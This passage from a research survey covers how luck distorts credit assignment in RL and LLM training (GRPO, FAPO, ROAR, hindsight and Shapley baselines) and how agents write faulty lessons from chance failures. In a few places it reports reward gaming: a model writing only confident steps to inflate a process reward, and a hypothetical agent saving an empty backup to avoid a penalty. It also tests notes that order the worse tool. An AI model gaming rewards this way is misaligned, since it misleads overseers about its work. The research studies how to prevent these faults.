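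Russo also describes a definition of success that preserves the original goal. The developer rescales returns to a range of 0 to 1, then labels each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. If −3,000 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1, runs with a backup count as successes 99.7% of the time and runs without one 98% of the time, so imitation favours backups again.

Return-conditioned imitation can still perform well when returns depend partly on chance. Rawat simulated a retailer who sets prices for perishable stock over 20 periods with random demand. A Decision Transformer and a simpler return-conditioned model earned 96.3% and 97.0% of the best possible return, about the same as the 96.8% from copying the recorded prices without a target return. The recorded prices were already good, so aiming for a higher return could make little difference. When most of the recorded prices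 were random, both models fell to 86%, while plain copying still earned at least 95%.

### Comparing runs within a group

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces several answers to the same question, and a checker scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

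$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The group average acts as the baseline, so developers don't have to train a separate network to estimate one. The average includes each answer's own score, so it isn't quite independent of that answer. But *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* shows that this only multiplies the update by a constant, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

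Dividing by the standard deviation is more serious, because it removes information about how much was at stake. Suppose the agent skips the backup in four of a group of eight runs of the database task, scored by minutes lost. If no data are lost, each run without a backup gets an advantage of +1 and each run with one gets −1. If one of the four runs without a backup loses its data, that run gets −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38 each, including the three that skipped the backup and were lucky.

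| | Total advantage of the four runs that skip: no disaster | Total advantage: one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| With division | +4 | −1.5 |
| Without division | +20 | −1,480 |

About 92% of such groups contain no disaster. With division, GRPO therefore favours skipping on average, and collecting more groups of eight will not correct this. Other mixtures of backups and skips give the same result. Without division, the average update favours backups. Much larger groups would also help, because each would contain disasters at close to their true rate.

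Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a related bias in models trained to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The models earned more reward for assigning a higher probability to the outcome that occurred. In a simulation with known probabilities, models trained with GRPO predicted 1% whenever the true probability was below 50%, and 99% whenever it was above. Their predictions differed from the true frequencies by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points when GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards was removed. When they trained a language model to predict the results of real gene experiments, the gap was 29 points with the division and 4 without it.

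The bias arises because a confident model's scores vary most when the unlikely outcome happens. Dividing by that larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Accuracy hardly changed in either experiment, so a developer who checked only whether the model picked the more likely outcome would have missed the problem. A model trained this way to estimate the hazard rate of database changes would probably give the lowest figure available.

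In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes, where the division can make forecasts too confident or too cautious, or shift probability from one outcome to another. They also trained a forecasting model without the division on 1,028 real events, each with only one observed outcome, using a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting the true probabilities. On later events, the model's Brier score, which measures forecasting error, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Single chance outcomes can therefore teach a model to judge risks better if the training doesn't distort them.

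### Lucky guesses

A maths problem has a fixed answer, but a model can still reach it by luck, through a guess or two mistakes that cancel out. When a checker marks answers only right or wrong, GRPO's formula simplifies to

$$\hat{A}_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{right}}}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
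|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone right answer therefore gets seven times the weight of a right answer in a group where seven are right. This is useful if the model reached it through good reasoning that it rarely produces, but a lucky guess gets the same weight. GRPO also applies the same advantage to every word of an answer, so any bad reasoning before the guess becomes more likely too.

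Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of this credit that comes from guessing. The spurious advantage is largest when there are few possible answers. If a model works out the answer to a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, about 69% of its right answers will be guesses.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary maths training has the same problem, because 56% of the questions in a common training set have answers from a limited range, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10. But their own estimates imply that a random guess would be right only about 1.5% of the time across the whole set.

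Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same weight and scales the weights of wrong answers so that each group still balances. A very small model averaged 36.6% over eight maths tests when trained with SignBalance, up from 34.2% with GRPO. Its score on one multiple-choice test rose from 65.6% to 71.9%, but its score on MATH-500, where guessing rarely works, fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. One would expect this pattern, because SignBalance removes the extra weight on rare successes whether they come from luck or insight.

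In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a separate model to check three language models' correct answers and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained a model on maths problems with reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model answered more problems correctly, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

Flawed answers still helped the model early in training. When Ding and colleagues penalised them as heavily as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better at competition problems. Their method, FAPO, therefore scores a sound right answer 1, a flawed right answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. While wrong answers outnumber sound ones, a flawed answer scores above the group's average, so training makes it more probable. Once sound answers outnumber wrong ones, a flawed answer scores below average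 and becomes less probable. Models trained this way scored higher and used flawed reasoning less often.

FAPO needs a second model to judge the reasoning. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, tried to do without one. Their method, ROAR, gives right answers a bonus for resembling the rest of the group. For each of 126 problems, they took two of the model's right answers, the one whose reasoning was most like the other right answers and the one whose reasoning was least like them. People who didn't know which was which found spurious reasoning, meaning unresolved errors or too little support for the answer, in 22% of the typical answers and 35% of the unusual ones.

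They then audited 100 problems that models trained by four different methods had all answered correctly. The reasoning was spurious in 18% of ROAR's answers and 32% of GRPO's. With only 100 problems, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 26 percentage points. A method that rewards unusual answers did worst, at 37%. The evidence that ROAR also improves accuracy is weaker. ROAR beat GRPO by 6.0 points in the main run but by only 1.7 on average over three runs with different random seeds.

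As Son and colleagues acknowledge, agreement is an imperfect sign of good reasoning because many answers can share the same mistake. If an agent skipped the backup in nearly every run, a bonus for agreement would reward skipping it.

### Rewarding the result or the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores the steps that led to it. Scoring the steps seems the obvious way to avoid rewarding luck. Supporters of outcome rewards argue that outcome rewards are much harder to game. If a simple rule compares the final answer with the correct one, a model has few ways to score well except by being right. A model that grades reasoning makes mistakes, which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

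Ding and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that were correct before the first error. The model began to write down only the steps it was confident about. Its scores rose at first and then stalled. Grading was also difficult, because many of the models they tested as judges objected to trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction.

This reply is strong for maths problems with many possible answers, where guessing usually fails, but weaker for risky actions that usually succeed. A check that the database works at the end is accurate and hard to cheat, yet it passes 49 out of 50 runs in which the agent skipped the backup. A penalty for skipping the backup would apply to all 50, but the agent might learn to avoid the penalty by saving an empty file. The engineer could then test whether each backup can be restored. This also checks a result,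 but one that depends on what the agent did rather than on whether the change happened to go wrong.

FAPO and ROAR combine the two kinds of reward, but use the quality of the reasoning only to rank right answers against one another. A wrong answer therefore never beats a right one, which limits the damage from misjudging the steps. This works in maths, where a wrong answer nearly always contains a mistake. But a careful agent can back up its data and still lose both copies in a fire, and neither method would give it credit for the backup. To correct for bad luck as well as good, a method would have to trust a judgement of the steps over the result, which would give up some of the protection that outcome rewards provide.

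## Counterfactual credit assignment: separating an action's effect from luck

Another way to correct for luck is to keep the result but compare it with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing, such as the action or the luck, had been different. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so a learning algorithm has to estimate it from later events in the run, a model of the environment or a replay.

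### Baselines that use later events

In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) describe a girl called Alice who joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. Ordinary policy-gradient training would make everything Alice did more probable. Subtracting an ordinary baseline would not solve this, because before the game Alice could only assume that Megan was average and that their team had an even chance of winning. If the baseline also accounts for Megan's actual skill, the win is roughly as expected, and Alice gets almost no credit for it.

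This is a hindsight baseline, the return expected given both the situation and a summary $\Phi$ of what happened later. The update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \big(G - V(s_t, \Phi_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The summary must carry no information about the action. Megan's skill qualifies, because it would have been the same however Alice played, but the final score does not. The reason becomes clear from the baseline's average contribution to the update in one situation:

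$$\sum_{\phi} P(\phi \mid s)\, V(s,\phi) \sum_a P(a \mid s, \phi)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

If the summary gives no information about the action, then $P(a \mid s, \phi)$ equals $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ and the inner sum is 0, as it is for an ordinary baseline. If the summary changes the probabilities of the actions, the inner sum is generally not 0, and the baseline itself pushes the policy in some direction.

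That push can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose the database agent makes a backup half the time, and the baseline depends on whether 3,000 minutes of work were lost. Work can be lost only if the agent skipped the backup, so a loss reveals the action. In runs with a loss, the baseline is −3,000, which matches the actual return, so skipping is not penalised. In all other runs, the baseline is about −5, so making a backup receives a credit of −5 and a harmless skip receives +5, which teaches the agent to skip backups.

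Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction that makes it possible to use some summaries that reveal something about the action. It works only if every action remains possible given the summary, so it doesn't work for a summary that includes lost work, which rules out a backup. The correction can also make the updates noisier.

Engineers often don't know which later events the action affected. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one neural network to produce a summary of the run that helps predict the return, and another to guess the action from that summary. Training penalises the first network when its summary helps the second. ESPER trains networks against each other in a similar way, but for the opposite purpose, to keep luck out of a summary of what the agent did.

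The separation is never perfect. In a simple test where the reward was the quality of the choice plus random noise, the method still performed well as the noise grew, while ordinary training got much worse. But with very little noise, it did worse than ordinary training. The summary still revealed something about the action, so the algorithm counted part of the agent's effect as chance. If the summary revealed the action completely, every action would get a credit of 0, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

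Their key-to-door game shows what the method does well. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, for no immediate reward. In the second room it collects ten apples, which are worth either 10 points each or 1 point each for the whole game. In the third room it earns 1 point for opening a door, if it has the key. The credit for taking or ignoring the key, with baselines computed for an agent that always takes the apples and never takes the key, is as follows:

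| | Valuable apples | Cheap apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, agent takes key and opens door | +46 | −44 |
| Ordinary baseline, agent ignores key | +45 | −45 |
| Hindsight baseline, agent takes key and opens door | +1 | +1 |
| Hindsight baseline, agent ignores key | 0 | 0 |

The key is worth 1 point in every case, but with an ordinary baseline, variation in the reward for apples makes that contribution hard to detect. A standard method needed around 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the hindsight method learned quickly and consistently.

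### When only one action is exposed to the luck

The price of apples affects the return equally whether or not the agent takes the key. The effect of database corruption, however, depends on whether the agent made a backup, because corruption adds 3,000 minutes if the agent skipped it and no extra time otherwise.

A hindsight baseline can validly depend on whether the change corrupted the data, because making a backup doesn't affect that and the agent can check it whether or not it made one. If the agent makes a backup half the time, the baseline is −5 when the change goes well, halfway between −10 with a backup and 0 without one. When the change corrupts the data, the baseline is −1,505, halfway between −10 and −3,000.

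| What happens | Share of runs | Return | Credit with ordinary baseline (−35) | Credit with hindsight baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up, change goes well | 49% | −10 | +25 | −5 |
| Backs up, change corrupts the data | 1% | −10 | +25 | +1,495 |
| Skips, change goes well | 49% | 0 | +35 | +5 |
| Skips, change corrupts the data | 1% | −3,000 | −2,965 | −1,495 |

With either baseline, skipping gets −25 on average and backing up gets +25. The hindsight baseline halves the variance of the update, because the agent also learns from runs in which a backup saved the data. In a batch of 60 runs with 30 skipped backups, an ordinary baseline gives an update in the wrong direction 55% of the time. With the hindsight baseline, that happens only if all 60 changes go well, which has a 30% chance.

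Skipping still gets positive credit in 98% of the runs where the agent skips. That credit falls from +35 to +5, but the credit for making a backup also falls and is now negative unless the change goes wrong.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, explain when comparisons of this kind help. Their method starts from one real run and uses a learned model to predict how it would have gone with other actions and the same luck. The returns of these imagined runs then serve as the baseline. They divide luck into two parts:

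$$G(\text{action}, u) = \underbrace{V(u)}_{\text{average over actions}} + \underbrace{G(\text{action}, u) - V(u)}_{\text{effect of this action, given the luck}}$$

Here $u$ stands for everything random in the environment. The variation in $V(u)$ is luck that doesn't depend on the action, so comparing actions under the same $u$ removes it. The second part can also vary with $u$, because an action may help under some conditions and hurt under others, and the comparison doesn't remove that variation.

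For groups of four runs, Kim and colleagues can guarantee that shared luck gives less noise than separate luck only if the standard deviation of the first part is at least 3.8 times that of the second. The apples example meets this condition because its second part doesn't vary. In the backup example, both standard deviations are 210 minutes, so the guarantee doesn't apply. There, an update from one real run and three same-luck replays has about 75% more variance than one from four separate runs, because if the change happened to go well, it goes well in all three replays too. Replays still let the agent make one real change instead of four, but however many are added, the variance stays at least half that of a single run.

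Their own experiments mostly involve luck that occurs regardless of what the agent does. One used the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random. Agents trained with same-luck replays from a learned model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained on freshly imagined futures. The second group's results varied so much across the 15 training runs (standard deviation 14 percentage points) that a few failed runs may account for most of the gap.

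### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as a second player, called nature. The agent chooses an action, and then nature chooses which state follows. Leaving out discounting, they show that the return of any run is

$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \big[\underbrace{A(s_t, a_t)}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})}_{\text{luck}}\big]$$

$$B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

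$V(s_0)$ is the average return from the start, and $A$ is the advantage of each action. The luck term compares the state that followed with the average of all the states that could have followed the same action. For the agent that makes a backup half the time, the split is as follows:

| What happens | Average return | Skill | Luck | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent backs up | −35 | +25 | 0 | −10 |
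| It skips and the data survive | −35 | −25 | +60 | 0 |
| It skips and loses the data | −35 | −25 | −2,940 | −3,000 |

The skill term for skipping the backup is −25 whether or not the data survive, so a lucky run no longer counts in favour of skipping. With the hindsight baseline it still does, because that baseline compares skipping with making a backup under the luck that actually occurred. The luck term in the decomposition compares the lucky and unlucky outcomes of skipping.

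To calculate that average, though, the algorithm needs a model of what could have followed and how often. Pan and Schölkopf train a separate network for this on recorded runs. Like ESPER, the method will go wrong if the records contain no disaster. The luck term will probably be near 0, and the estimated skill of skipping will be +5.

They tested the decomposition on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, training each agent for 10 million frames on a mixture of old and new experience. In games without chance, the luck term made no difference. In games with chance, agents trained with both terms scored highest, followed by those with only the skill term, then those with neither. The luck term added computation and settings to tune.

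### Sharing credit among many actions

A run usually contains many actions whose effects depend on one another. Suppose a change corrupts the data and everything else on the same disk. The agent recovers because it had made a backup and then moved it to another disk. Skipping either step would have lost 3,000 minutes. An algorithm that changes one action at a time will credit each step with saving 3,000 minutes, or 6,000 in total, although the two steps together saved only 3,000.

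Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoid this double counting. The method removes the contributions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each removal makes. In the example, whichever step is removed first makes a difference of 3,000 minutes and the other makes none, so each is assigned 1,500 minutes.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply this to the actions in a run. Let $f(Z)$ be the actual return minus the return of a replay in which other choices replace the set of actions $Z$. In a run of $T$ actions, the credit for action $t$ is

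$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

A run of 100 actions has $2^{100}$ such sets, so the algorithm samples them and uses each replay to update the credit of every action at once. The credits add up to the actual return minus the return with every action replaced. Li and colleagues prove that training on these credits instead of the original rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

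An action's credit depends on what replaces it in the comparison. During training, the replacements come from the agent's current policy, so an action gets credit only to the extent that it does better than the agent's usual behaviour. In a small game where an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, Li and colleagues compared the agent with one that moves at random and with one that already knows how to walk to the goal but ignores walls. All the steps shared the credit fairly evenly in the first comparison, but the steps after the door got almost none in the second, because the agent that knew the way would have taken them anyway.

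The main test separates skill from luck. An agent makes 100 choices between two actions, and the first choice leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, only the last choice matters, and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin flip near the start determines whether the reward is about 1 or about 0, whatever the agent does. An agent that has learned the last choice should take the skill branch, where its average reward is then twice as high. A training run counted as successful if the agent became more than 90% likely to make the right choices and stayed that way for 200 consecutive episodes.

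Li and colleagues compared their Shapley method with two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, and eight other ways of assigning credit, including that of Mesnard and colleagues. They trained each one 50 times per noise level. Without added noise, several of the other methods matched or beat the Shapley method. Hindsight credit assignment, which measures how much more probable an action looks once the outcome is known, failed even without noise because both branches end in the same final state. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over 100 steps, this gives the total reward a standard deviation of nearly 30 points, while the two branches differ by only half a point. REINFORCE and PPO failed, the other methods got worse, and the Shapley method did best.

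A second task gave a similar result. Only the first of 100 choices mattered, and every reward had noise with a standard deviation of 10. The Shapley method succeeded in all of its 1,000 runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%.

In these tests, the Shapley method needed at most a quarter as many episodes as the others, though it used twice as many simulated steps per episode. It also replays runs more often when they contain actions with large credits, so the results don't separate the effect of the Shapley values from that of the selective replay. In another task, which required up to 25 correct choices in a row, neither the Shapley values nor the selective replay was enough alone.

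Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to noise partly to luck shared by the real run and the replay. Their replays keep the recorded luck until the situation or action differs from the original, and then the simulator draws new luck. In the backup example, when the agent makes a backup, the replay sometimes skips it and draws new luck, so over many replays backing up gets its correct average of +25 whether or not the change corrupted anything. When the agent skips the backup and nothing breaks, the replay either skips it too, with the same clean result, or makes a backup and loses 10 minutes, so skipping still gets +5.

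### Replaying a language model's choices

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists several methods that train with counterfactual baselines or Shapley values. When an agent searches for information over several turns, part of the luck comes from the model itself, because it chooses each word partly at random. A good search query may get no credit because the model happened to word its final answer badly.

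In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) rerun an episode with one turn changed but the same random numbers for all later turns. They attach each random number to a turn, line and position, so a longer or shorter query doesn't shift the numbers that follow. If the new query makes little difference, the model tends to write the same words afterwards and the episodes end the same way. With fresh random numbers, they could easily end differently by chance.

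This cut the share of decisions credited in the wrong direction to 6.9%, from 21.7% with reruns that used fresh randomness. On seven question-answering tests, a small model trained with the method averaged 42.7% correct, against 37.4% with ordinary GRPO. Training used 70% more generated text, but that doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO with twice as much text reached only 38.1%.

The method works because the search tool, the documents and the grader always give the same output for the same input. Surio and colleagues note that other tools can be used if their outputs are stored. But if the stored output came from a successful database change, the change would succeed in every rerun. The agent would learn whether its other decisions mattered when the change succeeded, but not how risky it was to skip the backup.

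### Changing the luck instead of the action

If an agent skips a backup and the change goes well, making the backup under the same conditions would have taken 10 minutes and made no difference. But skipping it carried a 1 in 50 chance of losing 3,000 minutes. Although both statements are correct, only the second helps much with the next decision, because the agent won't know in advance whether that change will go well.

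Comparing an action with an alternative under the same luck removes the effect of luck that would have struck whatever the agent did. Suppose a slow server adds up to five hours to every run. A hindsight baseline that includes the delay removes its effect, and the engineer doesn't need to know how often the server is slow. This comparison doesn't remove luck that affects only the risky action. To remove that, the algorithm has to hold the action fixed and average over its possible outcomes.

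If the engineer knows the hazard rate, they can assign a return of −60 to every run that skips the backup, whatever happened. Each of those runs then gets a credit of −25, and each run with a backup gets +25. When the policy is equally likely to skip or make the backup, every run produces the same update, so the variance is zero.

If nobody knows the rate, the agent can rehearse the change on disposable copies of the database and use the average loss. Even with 300 copies, the estimated loss from skipping would typically be off by about 24 minutes, so the agent could usually, but not always, distinguish 60 minutes from 10.

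Near misses can help estimate an action's average return. If a colleague's stray copy rescues corrupted data, and such copies exist one time in ten, the run can be assigned a return of −2,700 instead of 0. The nuclear regulator uses the same reasoning when it calculates the conditional probability of core damage. But this removes only the luck of the rescue. A run in which the change never corrupted anything still has a return of 0, so the agent also needs to estimate how often corruption happens.

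An engineer can combine the two approaches by using a hindsight baseline for the server delay and an average over possible outcomes for the corruption. But the engineer has to know which kind of luck each one is, and an algorithm given only the total minutes lost can't distinguish them.

### What the estimates depend on

Knowing how often each outcome follows each action isn't enough to determine what would have happened in a particular run if the agent had acted differently. Mesnard and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which someone guesses the result of a fair coin toss. Under one model, the player wins if the guess matches the coin. Under another, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Data on guesses and wins alone can't distinguish the two models, because every guess wins half the time under both. But if a player has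 just won, the other guess would have lost under the first model and won under the second.

The backup example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the agent made a backup and the change then corrupted the data. If a fault in the change caused the corruption, the agent would have lost 3,000 minutes by skipping the backup. If a brief power dip caused it, skipping the backup would have moved the change ten minutes earlier, and the change would probably have gone well. Both explanations are compatible with a hazard rate of 1 in 50, and only evidence from outside the run, such as a power log, could distinguish them.

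Mesnard and colleagues argue that all models that fit the data imply the same average effect, and Kim and colleagues prove that their update is correct on average with any of them. The choice of model therefore matters little for training, although it affects how fast the agent learns. In a medical example by Mesnard and colleagues, a drug raises the recovery rate from one third to two thirds. In one model the drug never hurts anyone, and in another it cures some patients but prevents others from recovering. Giving the drug is the better choice under both models, but the credit for a single treatment varies six times as much under the second. Not knowing which model is right is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know whether one particular decision made the difference.

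A model that doesn't fit the data also causes problems in training. If a simulator corrupts only 1 change in 500, skipping loses 6 minutes on average and gets a credit of +2. Running the simulator longer only reinforces the agent's error. Kim and colleagues prove that the bias in their update is at most proportional to the model's average error in predicting returns. This bound is useful when small errors in the model produce small errors in the return. Here, the simulator's hazard rate is off by less than two percentage points, but its estimate of the average loss from skipping is off by 54 minutes. Li and colleagues' method also requires an environment that can be reset and rerun, which usually isn't possible with a live database.

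None of these methods can assign credit for a hazard that is missing from both the records and the model. Suppose a change made during the monthly billing run can also damage a second database, and no agent has ever made a change at that time. An agent that leaves the second database unprotected gets no blame, and the extra 10 minutes another agent spends copying it look wasted. The engineers could add the hazard to the simulator if someone thought of it, but they would still have to estimate its probability.

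## Lessons that language-model agents write from chance outcomes

Training can average out luck over thousands of runs, and counterfactual methods can remove some of it from each run. An agent that learns by writing lessons has much less protection against luck, because it may write a lesson after a single run.

### How agents write and read lessons

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design. An actor model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor then retries the task with the last few reflections, usually one to three, in its context. In a text game of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts.

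Shinn and colleagues point out that a useful reflection has to identify the action that caused the failure, which is the credit assignment problem again. But a wrong reflection doesn't last long in this design, because the agent retries the task at once and soon replaces old reflections with new ones.

In ReasoningBank, lessons last longer and carry over to other tasks. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a cycle with four steps:

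1. Before a task, the harness finds the most similar past task and adds the lessons from it to the agent's instructions.
2. After the task, the same language model judges whether the run succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
3. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.
4. The harness adds them to the memory and deletes nothing.

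The writing instruction in step 3 depends on the verdict in step 2. After a success, the model has to explain why the run succeeded and summarise the strategy. After a failure, it has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent another failure, so it has to look for a cause even if the run failed by chance.

An agent that ignored its failures would avoid learning from bad luck, but it would also lose useful lessons. On a set of online shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successful runs only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successful and failed runs.

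Later tests make these gains look less secure. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank and a similar method three times each with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. ReasoningBank raised the success rate on web-browsing tasks by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The tasks normally start with easier ones, and when the researchers shuffled them, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. With memory, results varied more between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons and less in 5, although three runs give only a rough measure of variation. Ye and colleagues explain that early chance results affect the lessons, which then affect later runs. Some lessons were bad for reasons other than luck, such as advice to use programming interfaces when the agent could only use a browser.

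### An experiment with assigned luck

Success in ordinary tests depends on both skill and luck, so these tests can't isolate the effect of luck on the lessons agents write. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) separated the two by assigning the results. The experiment uses 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task has two tools that cost the same, and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

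For each task, Nakayashiki scripted four previous runs in which an agent uses the better or worse tool, and the tool either works or returns a temporary error. A language model reads one of these runs and writes lessons from it, following ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes. A new session of the same model then sees the log, the result of the previous run and one note, and chooses which tool to call first in the next run. The note can be the lesson, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the design and analysis plan in advance, then tested 11 models and collected 90,084 valid answers.

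A single failure should not change which tool the agent chooses. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%. The margin was similar in all 256 tasks.

The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool for the next run.

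| Note the model read | After a chance failure of the better tool | After a lucky success of the worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from that result | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Lesson from the opposite result | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Order to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 12.0% |

With success rates like those in the sample task, the lessons from chance failures would cause about 2.7 extra failures in every 100 runs that follow.

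The main measure is how much more the previous result affected the choice when the model had a lesson than when it had an irrelevant fact. After a success of the better tool, models chose the worse one 0.1% of the time with either note, so the effect in percentage points is

$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2$$

or +0.112 as a proportion, with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126. For lucky successes of the worse tool, the effect was +0.002, with an interval that includes zero.

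News of the failure alone had little effect. Models that received the same news with an irrelevant fact instead of a lesson nearly always kept the better tool. A lesson from a failure also had little effect when models were told that the previous run had succeeded; they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The study did not test a note that repeats the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

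### How bad luck becomes bad advice

The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, so the effect for them was 0. For Qwen 3.8 Max, it was +0.352. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether Qwen writes worse lessons or follows them too readily.

One of Qwen's tasks was to make a backup. The better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196. After the better tool failed by chance, Qwen wrote a lesson to switch immediately to the other tool if one fails during a run. This is sensible advice once a tool has failed in that run. But in the next session, Qwen applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool, even though it noted that failures were independent.

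Grok 4.7 made the same mistake after a chance failure of a tool for building software. It wrote a lesson about switching tools during a run, and in the next session it started a new run with the worse tool, citing the earlier failure. Grok had also written a lesson against choosing a tool "from long-run averages alone", but it did not mention that advice in the session. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that about 1 run in 8 would fail anyway and that the failure did not show the choice was wrong. Nakayashiki selected the Qwen and Grok examples from cases where the lesson changed the choice, so they don't show how common such lessons are.

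A model that resists bad orders can still follow bad lessons. Kimi K3 never chose the worse tool in 1,024 answers after an order to use it, and Grok 4.7 chose it only four times. But both chose it more than 10% of the time after reading their own lessons from a chance failure. A test that only plants bad instructions in an agent's memory would not have revealed this problem.

In half the tasks, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent. The effect was +0.042 in those tasks and +0.181 in the others. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a lasting fault, so switching is not clearly a mistake. But models given an irrelevant fact had the same reason for suspicion, and they switched less than 1% of the time. The lesson made models more doubtful without giving them any new evidence. Where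 the log ruled out a lasting fault, the +0.042 effect is clearly an error.

A developer could add a similar statement to a real log, but only after checking that it is true, since real software failures often come in clusters.

### Changing the writing instructions

Nakayashiki tested two remedies. The first adds a note on decision quality to ReasoningBank's instructions. Under this note, the model should judge a decision by what the agent knew beforehand, should not treat one result as proof that the decision was right or wrong, and should recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second remedy gives the model the same instruction whether the agent succeeded or failed, and lets the model write that nothing needs to change.

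The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Original instructions | With note on decision quality | One instruction for both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
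| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The note on decision quality left most of the effect in place, much as people who agree that outcomes shouldn't count still show outcome bias. The single instruction worked better on average, but the improvement could come from its neutral wording, the option to change nothing, or both. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

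The note could also stop an agent from learning something useful, because a sound decision can still produce evidence that the next one should be different. Suppose a database agent has experience equivalent to one corruption in 400 changes. Skipping the backup loses 7.5 minutes on average, less than the 10 minutes a backup takes, so skipping is a sound decision. If the next change corrupts the data, the estimated corruption rate rises to 2 in 401 and the expected loss to about 15 minutes. The agent should now start making backups, but if it followed the note, it would recommend no change because the earlier decision was sound.

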